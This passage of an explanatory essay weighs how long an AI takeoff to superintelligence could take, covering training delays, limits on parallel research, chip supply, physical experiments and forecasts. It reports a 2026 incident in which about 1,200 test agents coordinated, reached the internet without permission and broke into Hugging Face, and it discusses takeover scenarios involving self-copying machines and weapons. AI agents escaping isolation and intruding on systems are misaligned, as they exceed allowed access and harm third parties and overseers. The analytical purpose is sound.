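The best reply to this argument is that a round of improvement might not require a new model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that months-long training is a bottleneck but think there may be ways around it. A developer might keep tuning one model and improving its scaffold, so that each round takes hours or days.

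At the current pace of software progress, a training run every three months would produce a model about 1.6 times as effective as the last. A developer could match this by improving the existing model by about 0.5% a day, provided the gains continued for all three months and covered the same range of abilities. Each day's gain would also help with the next day's research, without the wait for a training run to finish.

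Davidson's spreadsheet already includes part of this idea, since its model learns continuously, whereas Ege Erdil's version of the spreadsheet requires each new model to start from scratch. Davidson's middle case still takes 16 months. Continual updating removes the wait for a finished successor, but the additional learning still takes computation.

The spreadsheet leaves out gains from better scaffolds and from running the model more efficiently. Davidson thinks these gains, if large enough, could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining. They could also run out, as Ord expects for scaffold improvements. A developer might then need a new network design, which the existing parameters might not fit.

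There is little evidence from 2026 to settle this. Chan and colleagues, writing in September, say there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps such as training would slow progress. They mention repeated tuning and more efficient training as possible workarounds, but say it is unclear how far either can go. For repeated tuning, they cite a 2023 paper, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. An explosion through repeated tuning would need much more than a significant improvement, because the same model would have to keep improving after the easy gains ran out.

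A laboratory could test whether updates can replace full training runs by updating one model for a year and comparing it with a new model given the same total amount of training. If the updated model kept up, most rounds could take days. If it fell further behind each month, the laboratory would still need full training runs, and the takeoff would last at least as long as the longest run.

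## Could millions of AI researchers do the steps all at once?

The companies that build the most advanced AI employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research, a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. If they could divide up the steps between human-level AI and superintelligence and work on them all at once, the takeoff might be very short even if no single step got faster.

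The estimate is a simple division. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running its models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. That gives

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

or 20 million. The range allows for a day's work taking ten times as many tokens, or a tenth as many.

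The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. If it cost a hundred times as much, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that all the chips now serving customers would be used for research instead.

The 20 million are human equivalents, so they need not be separate agents working at human speed. Producing 500,000 tokens in eight hours takes about 17 tokens a second. At that pace, the same chips could run about 7 million agents round the clock or, if running agents faster didn't reduce the chips' total output, 700,000 agents working ten times as fast. The faster agents would get through a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time the larger group would need.

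### Two minutes to infinity

Taken literally, the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use predicts that this workforce would produce an almost instant takeoff. Their 17-month calculation leaves out the sudden increase in researchers when AIs replace humans. Suppose 2,000 people now double software's efficiency every 4.5 months, and 20 million AIs replace them. In the equation, the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ, so ten thousand times as many researchers make progress about 400,000 times as fast. The first doubling then takes 30 seconds, and the software's efficiency becomes infinite in about two minutes.

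The first doubling takes about 20 minutes if λ is 1, and still only 33 hours if λ is one half.

Chan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They point out that such equations break down in the limit, where infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time. No laboratory could finish a useful round of experiments in 30 seconds, however many researchers it had.

A toy example shows why researchers gain less by all working at once than by building on each other's results. Suppose ideas for improving a model vary in value along a bell curve, and the average idea makes no difference. The best of 1,000 ideas will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. So a thousand times as many researchers, each testing one idea at the same time, would find an improvement only about 50% larger. But if researchers test 1,000 ideas in ten rounds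 of 100, and each round builds on the winner of the last, they gain about 2.5 standard deviations per round, or 25 in total. These rounds have to happen in order, so if each takes a day, the whole process takes ten days, however many researchers there are.

In real research, though, several good ideas from the same round may work together. The more often they do, the more a large workforce can achieve at once.

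### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, tries to put this limit into the growth models. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same things twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research may not produce twice as many ideas, because two teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea.

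His model adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and put the results back together. The useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort, what parallelization technology can use)

If a laboratory has 20 million AI researchers but its tools can organise only 100,000 of them, the other 19.9 million add nothing. If λ is 1, the first doubling in the calculation above would then take almost three days instead of 20 minutes.

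Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A very accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests in parallel, but someone has to build the simulator first. Better tools might later let them redesign the whole factory much more quickly, so the maximum speed of improvement can rise, but it is finite at any given moment.

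AI research has the same problem in two forms. One is the serial depth of experiments. Each experiment, such as a training run, contains a chain of calculations that have to happen in order. A laboratory can't avoid this by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

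The other is coordination. Researchers have to choose different problems, learn from one another's results and combine their work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, under which the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. If each of 20 million AIs read one token a day from every other, together they would read 400 trillion tokens a day, forty times as many as their chips can write. They would have to work in smaller groups and pass on summaries, and something would have to decide who needs to know what.

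### How fast the ceiling rises

Trammell thinks the tools for parallel work have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers extremely quickly. He considers three cases. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows, but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

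Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. The equation from Chan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the difference matters. Suppose the first doubling of software quality still takes 4.5 months, and each doubling raises the number of researchers who can usefully work together by a fixed percentage. The figures below are illustrative and are not Trammell's.

| Rise in usable researchers with each doubling of software | Result |
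|---|---|
| 100% | infinity after about 19 months |
| 80% | infinity after about 39 months |
| 65% | a doubling every 4.5 months, with no acceleration |
| 50% | each doubling takes about 14% longer than the last |

The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 1.39 in every row. So an estimate of *r* above 1 isn't enough to show whether progress will explode, because it comes from a time when researchers were probably the scarcer input. Using it to predict what happens after automation ignores the limit Trammell describes, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers will always speed up progress by the same proportion, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 20 million to 40 million.

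Eth and Davidson argue from historical estimates that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell agrees that such estimates are informative. There is no explosion in his model either if software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But if software has improved faster, we still need to know how quickly the ceiling can rise.

He nevertheless thinks that automating research will "still probably" produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of when it would happen and how long it would take, which bears directly on whether a takeoff could last only minutes or days. Even in his most favourable case, the ceiling would have to rise as fast as a workforce that might grow ten-thousandfold almost overnight.

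### Sharing the chips

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory with 2,000 human researchers sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments, or 50 per researcher. If 20 million AIs replace the humans, each AI gets one chip for about seven minutes a day.

How much this slows progress depends on whether reasoning can replace experiments. If AIs can work out most of the answers in advance, a few well-chosen tests may be enough. But if every promising idea needs a large test, most of the 20 million AIs will spend their time waiting to run one.

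In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for the answer in how companies spent their money. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per worker, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. When it is below 1, the fixed supply eventually limits output, however much labour is added. At zero, the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

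Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of their model. In the first, research depends on the raw amount of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for computing power.

The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power. Together, these trends give a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

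The two versions give different results because they count experiments differently. Suppose a company's research computing power and its largest training run both grow a thousandfold. The company can run a thousand times as many experiments if they can stay the same size, but only as many as before if they have to grow with the largest training run. Better algorithms don't raise the number in the second case, because they make the experiments and the largest training run more efficient in the same proportion.

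If the first version is right, a software intelligence explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips. Under the second, it can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. The only figure for how companies divided their computing power came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company and every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. They admit this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less secure than they suggest. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the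 cost of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers could choose their experiments better. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, a laboratory that ran only the successful ones would make progress twenty times as fast with the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts in some situations. But once every experiment succeeds, progress can get faster only if the improvements become larger or the experiments use less computing power.

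Experiments would take less computing power if researchers could learn from small models how a large one would behave. If a test can be a thousandth the size of the largest training run, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size experiment. Small tests are also quicker. On the same chips, a test a thousandth the size of a 90-day run takes about two hours. Good extrapolation would therefore help with both limits, the supply of chips and the wait between one idea and the next.

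Developers already extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve the methods. But the value of some ideas becomes clear only at large scale. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on small models, for example, could have underestimated it. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed advantage from extrapolation doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If experiments and labour can't replace each other, an explosion would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the same chips provided more and more useful experiments.

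### Better researchers and better teams

Trammell also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could improve their intelligence and "research taste", the judgement to tell which projects are worth pursuing, much faster than people can. In the bell-curve example, a single researcher whose average idea was five standard deviations above the ordinary average would do slightly better than a million ordinary researchers choosing the best of their ideas, and would need only one experiment.

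Using smarter researchers is probably the best answer to the limits on parallel work, since it needs neither a huge team nor a huge number of chips. But smarter researchers are the product of a round of improvement, so the first human-level systems can't use their successors' better judgement to shorten that round.

Copies of an AI should also be easier to organise than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the rest, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. The jump would raise that limit without removing it, and would come at the start of a takeoff, when it could make the most difference to the total time.

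Copies of an AI are easy to organise because they are similar, but this also makes them likely to have the same ideas and blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. He regards the lack of variety in today's AI teams as a severe limitation, but expects developers will eventually be able to make them more varied than human teams by training copies differently.

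### Testing teams of different sizes

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, and measuring how much progress each group makes. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and measure how much larger a group could get before that happened. A larger group that gets further will also face harder problems, so the experiment has to separate that effect from crowding.

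He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In a July proposal for comparing people and AI agents by cost, METR (2026) says the record of past improvements gives a rough idea of how much human effort each one took, and estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. A figure like this would help experimenters allow for the growing difficulty.

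They would also need to run the experiment twice, once with a fixed number of chips and once with more chips for larger teams. If a thousand agents did no better than a hundred on the same chips, the cause could be poor coordination or too few chips to run their experiments. If they still did no better with ten times as many chips, poor coordination would be the more likely cause.

AI agents have already set records in the contest. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used some 14,000 chip-hours. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The experiment shows that agents can make progress on the problem, but it did not test whether a larger team would make progress faster.

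The closest test so far seems to be in *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research paper by Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026). They gave teams of AI agents six hours to recreate large pieces of software without internet access. Every team used the same model. The table shows the share of tests that the finished programs passed, first as an average over five programs and then for pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

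| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | not given |
| 32 | 26.5% | not given |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1% |

Adding agents kept helping, even beyond a hundred, but going from 128 to 1,024 on pandoc added only about four percentage points. Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took roughly a third of the time. If the work had divided perfectly, they would have needed less than six minutes.

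Recreating software is probably easier to divide than research, because the agents know from the start what the finished program should do. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has used far larger groups for research, with around 10,000 agents working at once to produce its claimed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That shows a very large group can contribute to one problem, but it doesn't show how much longer a group of 100 would have taken.

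Smaller tests suggest the benefit of adding agents varies widely with the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21% in one case. They brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from extra agents on work that divides easily, but little benefit or worse results on work with more sequential steps.

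Coordination can fail even between two agents. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a pair that shared notes on a programming task but still duplicated each other's work on two features within 13 minutes. The first time, neither could yet see the other's attempt. The second time, one had announced its plan, but the other had not reread the relevant note.

Better organisation can prevent some of this waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote small programs that run on AI chips. Teams that shared their findings and gave each member a specialised role produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently.

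Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work in a team, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. Compared with one agent that wrote the same amount of text, the team reached similar average scores in about a third of the estimated time. Two other models without this training did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they used the same team software. Agents can therefore learn to work in parallel, which is one way to raise Trammell's ceiling. But learning this took a separate training run, and some of the practice tasks lasted more than five hours.

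## Which steps in the physical world would still take time?

AI systems can write and test software inside a data centre, but building a chip factory takes concrete and machinery, and testing a drug takes living cells. Physical work like this could cause delays at two points. AI might need it to become superintelligent, for example if better software isn't enough without better chips. A superintelligent AI might also need it to change much outside its computers. Only the first delay would make the takeoff longer, but the second would give people more time between the takeoff and its effects.

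### From better software to more factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The table's last column gives their very rough guesses at how much each loop could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Room for improvement |
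|---|---|---|---|
| Software | finds better algorithms and training data | training a new model: about 3 months | a trillion times |
| Chip technology | designs better chips and chip-making machines | refitting factories and printing a stock of chips: many months | a million times |
| Chip production | builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | building the factories: years | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

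The delays also vary within each loop. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia chip design straight away. But when ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invents a better machine, engineers have to build and install it before it can print anything.

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. If that loop is enough to reach superintelligence, the other two loops hardly affect the length of the takeoff. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software became a thousand times as good in less than 18 months. A chip factory begun on the first day might not have opened by then.

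Forethought's trillionfold figure is the product of two improvements in learning efficiency. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so the first 100,000-fold improvement would only make AI as efficient a learner as a person. The remaining ten-millionfold is a guess about how much better than the brain a learner could be. If computing power keeps improving AI as it has so far, the full trillionfold improvement would be worth about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

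In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly and then slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. That is about the size of the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which may not be enough to get from human level to superintelligence. If it isn't, the rest of the takeoff would have to wait for better chips and perhaps new factories.

The software loop alone has the shortest delays but is also the least certain to work. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with that loop alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. For factories, it reasons that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build.

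The delays could shrink as technology improves. A fruit fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Since each fly has a brain, Forethought takes this as proof that some kind of computing hardware can double in days. It adds that a fly's brain isn't a general-purpose computer, so general-purpose chips might take longer to double. Someone would also still have to use today's tools to build the first factory capable of such fast doubling.

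The laws of physics also limit computing, but much later than practical problems do. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that ordinary computation needs to erase one bit of information. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a millionfold before they came close to this limit, but only about a hundredfold with the current approach to making them.

Forethought considers a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is scarce and training takes time. Both limits apply even if AI never needs a new chip.

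A superintelligence might also need knowledge that nobody has yet. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test a change to their own software, but that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback from the real world. An AI without a laboratory could perhaps become far better than any person at reasoning from the same biological evidence, but it could not learn the result of an experiment that nobody has done unless existing data already imply that result.

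### What a million geniuses would wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the ideas that it would transform the world in seconds or days and that it would add very little.

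His first reason is that processes in the outside world take time. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, and greater intelligence might not help them choose among these without new results from an accelerator.

Some systems are also too complex to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days. The remaining limits Amodei lists are people, whose laws and habits can delay even good technology, and the laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can change.

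A cell-culture experiment shows how much time thinking can save. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a drug affects a certain kind of cell, and the work takes 30 days.

| Step | Now | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | 6 days | 0 |
| Grow the cells | 14 days | 14 days |
| Add the drug and wait | 3 days | 3 days |
| Measure the cells | 1 day | 1 day |
| Analyse the results and choose the next step | 6 days | 0 |
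| Total | 30 days | 18 days |

If the project needs ten such experiments in a row, instant thinking cuts it from 300 days to 180. But a cleverer researcher might learn as much from four well-chosen experiments, which would take 72 days. If all four can use the same kind of cell, the laboratory can grow every batch at the start, and the project takes 14 days plus four rounds of four days, or 30 days. More than half of the time saved comes from choosing and arranging the experiments better, and the rest from thinking faster.

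Cells would still need time to grow and react to a drug. Better instruments might shorten the measurement, and a laboratory with cells in stock could skip growing them. But if the drug takes three days to act, four experiments run one after another still take at least twelve days.

Clinical trials are harder to speed up. To find out whether a treatment keeps people alive for two years, doctors have to follow patients for two years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. Amodei thinks much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to detect. Detecting a benefit five times as large takes roughly a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks it could arguably have been two. Even two months is far longer than the takeoffs that Bostrom calls fast.

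Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten is also an average of a hundred per year, so his scepticism must come from the delay before results arrive. Laboratories can run thousands of projects at once, but each project needs a certain number of attempts, and a single year may be too short for them.

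*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes close to Amodei's estimate. It estimates that technology will probably advance by at least a hundred years' worth within ten years, even allowing for physical experiments and equipment.

These are estimates of how fast AI could change science and medicine, and are little guide to how long AI would take to become superintelligent. Amodei thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, and he expects it to keep getting smarter quickly. But he expects the extra intelligence to make less and less difference once other factors are slowing the work.

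### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's argument into a formula. Benjamin Jones, an economist, treats research as a large number of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The pace of research is a kind of average of how much of each task gets done:

pace of research = (average of rᶿ)^(1/θ)

*r* is the output of a task, and θ sets how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and one infinitely productive task makes the whole project infinitely fast. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, so with two equally important tasks, making one infinitely productive only doubles the pace.

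Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which θ was always below zero and about −1 in the median field. They come from differences between the people in research teams, so they are indirect evidence about machines. He also finds it telling that computers now take a minute to do calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

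When θ is −1, Jones's results imply that infinitely productive machines can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/*u*², where *u* is the share of the research budget spent on tasks that don't improve. Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest on people. The last row of the table extends his formula to a case he doesn't calculate.

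| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of budget unchanged | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials now do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of it | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of it, plus a quarter of human work | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of it, plus nine-tenths of human work | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Half of it, plus all human work | 1/6 | 36 times |

The 225-fold figure applies if microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. The last row is closer to what Amodei has in mind, since AI does all the human work but half of the equipment and materials stay as they are. A century of progress would then take almost three years.

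The share is squared because research benefits in two ways. The improved tasks no longer delay it, and the laboratory can spend all its money on the remaining tasks. The second benefit disappears if money can't speed up those tasks. Buying more incubators, for example, doesn't make cells divide faster. If the remaining tasks consist of waiting, Amdahl's law sets the limit again, with the share measured in time. In the cell-culture example, 18 of the 30 days are waiting, so instant thinking makes each experiment at most 1.67 times as fast.

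Jones expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. It could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, because almost all of the work is thinking, but it might make only a modest difference in drug development or particle physics. AI research is closer to software design, although its experiments also take computing time. A takeoff could therefore be much faster than the scientific revolution that people expect to follow it.

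But his model assumes a fixed list of tasks. A superintelligence might reach the same result without the slowest ones, as the better-chosen cell experiments did on a small scale.

### Are any of the bottlenecks decisive?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel go through seven possible bottlenecks listed by the futurist Anders Sandberg. They think none would prevent an intelligence explosion.

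| Possible bottleneck | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI |
| Slow experiments | Better and more numerous scientists would find quicker methods |
| Complexity of the AI's software | The AI could leave the software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Shortage of hardware | This would slow only the early stages |
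| Bandwidth | AIs could divide up the research and rarely wait for one another |
| Speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that electronics could be a thousand times faster before this mattered |

Their answer on experiments is that more scientists, or smarter ones, should find faster ways to do them. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, for example, an AI might get the same information from clever tests on a tiny scale. They point out that companies complain about the cost and shortage of researchers, but not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had run short of scientists and also reached the maximum speed of experiments.

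That is a good reason to think experiments can get faster, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much. The shortage of researchers may also be hiding how slow experiments are. A laboratory with too few people to analyse its results has little reason to mind waiting for them. With millions of AI researchers, it would notice the delay immediately.

Loosemore and Goertzel's answer on software has a different weakness if the question is speed. Moving to faster hardware means designing and making new chips, and each round of that takes many months or years, longer than a round of software changes. They can accept the delay because they would call a thousandfold rise in intelligence an explosion even if it took a century. They also say that their picture of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that the speed of experiments does not become a significant limit. They argue that nothing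 on the list would stop an explosion, but several items on it could still make it slow.

### Routes that avoid the slow steps

People who expect sudden effects can accept that factories and clinical trials take time, but they doubt that a superintelligence would need them. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around the bottlenecks Amodei describes.

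A superintelligence would start with everything people have already built. It could use the internet, order goods from existing companies and pay people to do what it couldn't. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that the first stage of rapid industrial growth will come from people working under AI direction, before there are enough robots. An AI could also replace some experiments with calculation. DeepMind's AlphaFold program, for example, can often predict in minutes a protein shape that used to take months of laboratory work to find.

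A reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) quotes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order. The proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds a better machine. A few days later, the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom.

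The essay's author replies that a few days of mail would deliver only a tiny amount of protein. Taking on the world's governments would take a great deal of material, which would require laboratories, factories and permits. The reader answers that the machines could copy themselves. If they doubled every 100 seconds, they could grow from almost nothing into a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, with "no lawyers required".

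Repeated doubling makes up for a small start very quickly, but it doesn't supply raw materials. Another reader points out that uranium is spread thinly through seawater. At the concentration this reader gives, making a million bombs would take the uranium from almost two million cubic kilometres of sea, about half the volume of the Mediterranean. (The reader's own total is ten times too high.) The first reader concedes the point about uranium but says a superintelligence could find other weapons.

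The 100-second doubling time is about a thousand times shorter than a fruit fly's. No known law of physics obviously forbids it, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials nearly that fast. The scenario works only if the AI can design one correctly with hardly any experiments, and whether it could is disputed.

AlphaFold shows that a trained model can replace a slow physical measurement, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Jones adds that predicting protein shapes much faster has not, on its own, sped up drug design very much. The critique argues that most simulations of real systems need far too much computing power to replace experiments. A superintelligence might find shortcuts that make some simulations practical, but it would still have to check the shortcuts against reality, at least the first time it used them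 for something new.

### Effects that need only software

A superintelligence could do some things without making anything physical. The times in the table are rough estimates for a superintelligence that starts with today's factories and laboratories.

| Effect | What has to move, grow or respond | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers and copying itself | nothing outside the computers | minutes to days |
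| Designing a molecule or a chip | nothing outside the computers | minutes to weeks |
| Persuading or hiring people | people, who have to read and reply | hours to weeks |
| Growing and testing cells | the cells | days to weeks |
| Showing that a drug helps patients | the patients' bodies | months to years |
| Opening a new chip factory | buildings and machines | years |

An incident in 2026 shows that the first kind of effect is possible well below superintelligence. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents separate hacking tests to complete in isolation. Without needing any new equipment, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

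Growth of the physical economy is at the other extreme. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but if the pace stayed steady, output would still take about ten years to grow a thousandfold. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests avoiding slow factories by growing biological robots, which would first have to be developed but might then multiply as quickly as insects.

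Harm can also spread faster than its remedy. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in computer security, because AI can speed up both. In biology, AI might help to design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. A superintelligence could therefore do damage much sooner than it could cure a disease.

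For everybody to die within Yudkowsky's "3 seconds", an AI would first have to make its weapon and spread it, which would take time. An AI that planned to survive its attack would also need electricity, cooling and repairs for its chips, which people provide today. Unless it already had robots that could run power stations and replace broken chips, killing everyone would soon shut it down too.

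## How long do forecasts give, and what do the measurements show?

The best-known quantitative forecasts put the length of takeoff at between a month and several years, and none assigns much probability to a takeoff of days. They are hard to compare because they define the start and end of takeoff differently. Some count from when AI can do all AI research and others from when it can do all the coding, and forecasters also disagree about what counts as superintelligence.

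### Two early estimates

Tom Davidson's 2023 model mainly covers the years leading up to human-level AI. In its review of the model, the blog Astral Codex Ten also quotes his best guess that it would take 1 to 12 months to go from AI that can do about all cognitive tasks as well as a professional to AI that very significantly surpasses people at them. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to multiply the research effort by more than ten. If the pace rose in proportion, software efficiency would double about every five weeks or faster.

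In a worked example, Davidson supposed that 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. He assumed that a doubling would be a hundred times harder by the time human-level AI arrived, so it would take 4 million researcher-years. A developer could run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of its training chips. They would complete the first doubling in about two weeks by this arithmetic, though Davidson put it at about a month. The calculation counts only labour, so waiting for experiments or training runs would add to the time.

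*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that AIs doing research would make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. Algorithms would become about 100,000 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling every three weeks on average. Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million of these AI researchers, with roughly a million times the research effort of a leading laboratory's few hundred people. But he assumes they would make progress only about ten times as fast, because they would have no more chips for experiments than people had.

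The assumption that a million times the research effort gives ten times the pace is very cautious compared with the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use. It implies that λ, the exponent for research effort, is about 0.17, while they set it to 1.40. Aschenbrenner concludes that the limit on chips means "not an overnight intelligence explosion". He also expects a few research tasks that are hard to automate to delay full automation by a couple of years.

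### Five forecasts

The two most detailed forecasts come from the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long the scenario's takeoff would last. In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) published a model to replace that one, along with Eli Lifland's own probabilities. The table also includes an estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute to work by Davidson that was unpublished as of April 2025.

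| Forecast | Clock starts with | Clock stops with | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that matches professionals at about all cognitive tasks | AI far better than people at about all of them | none given | 1 to 12 months |
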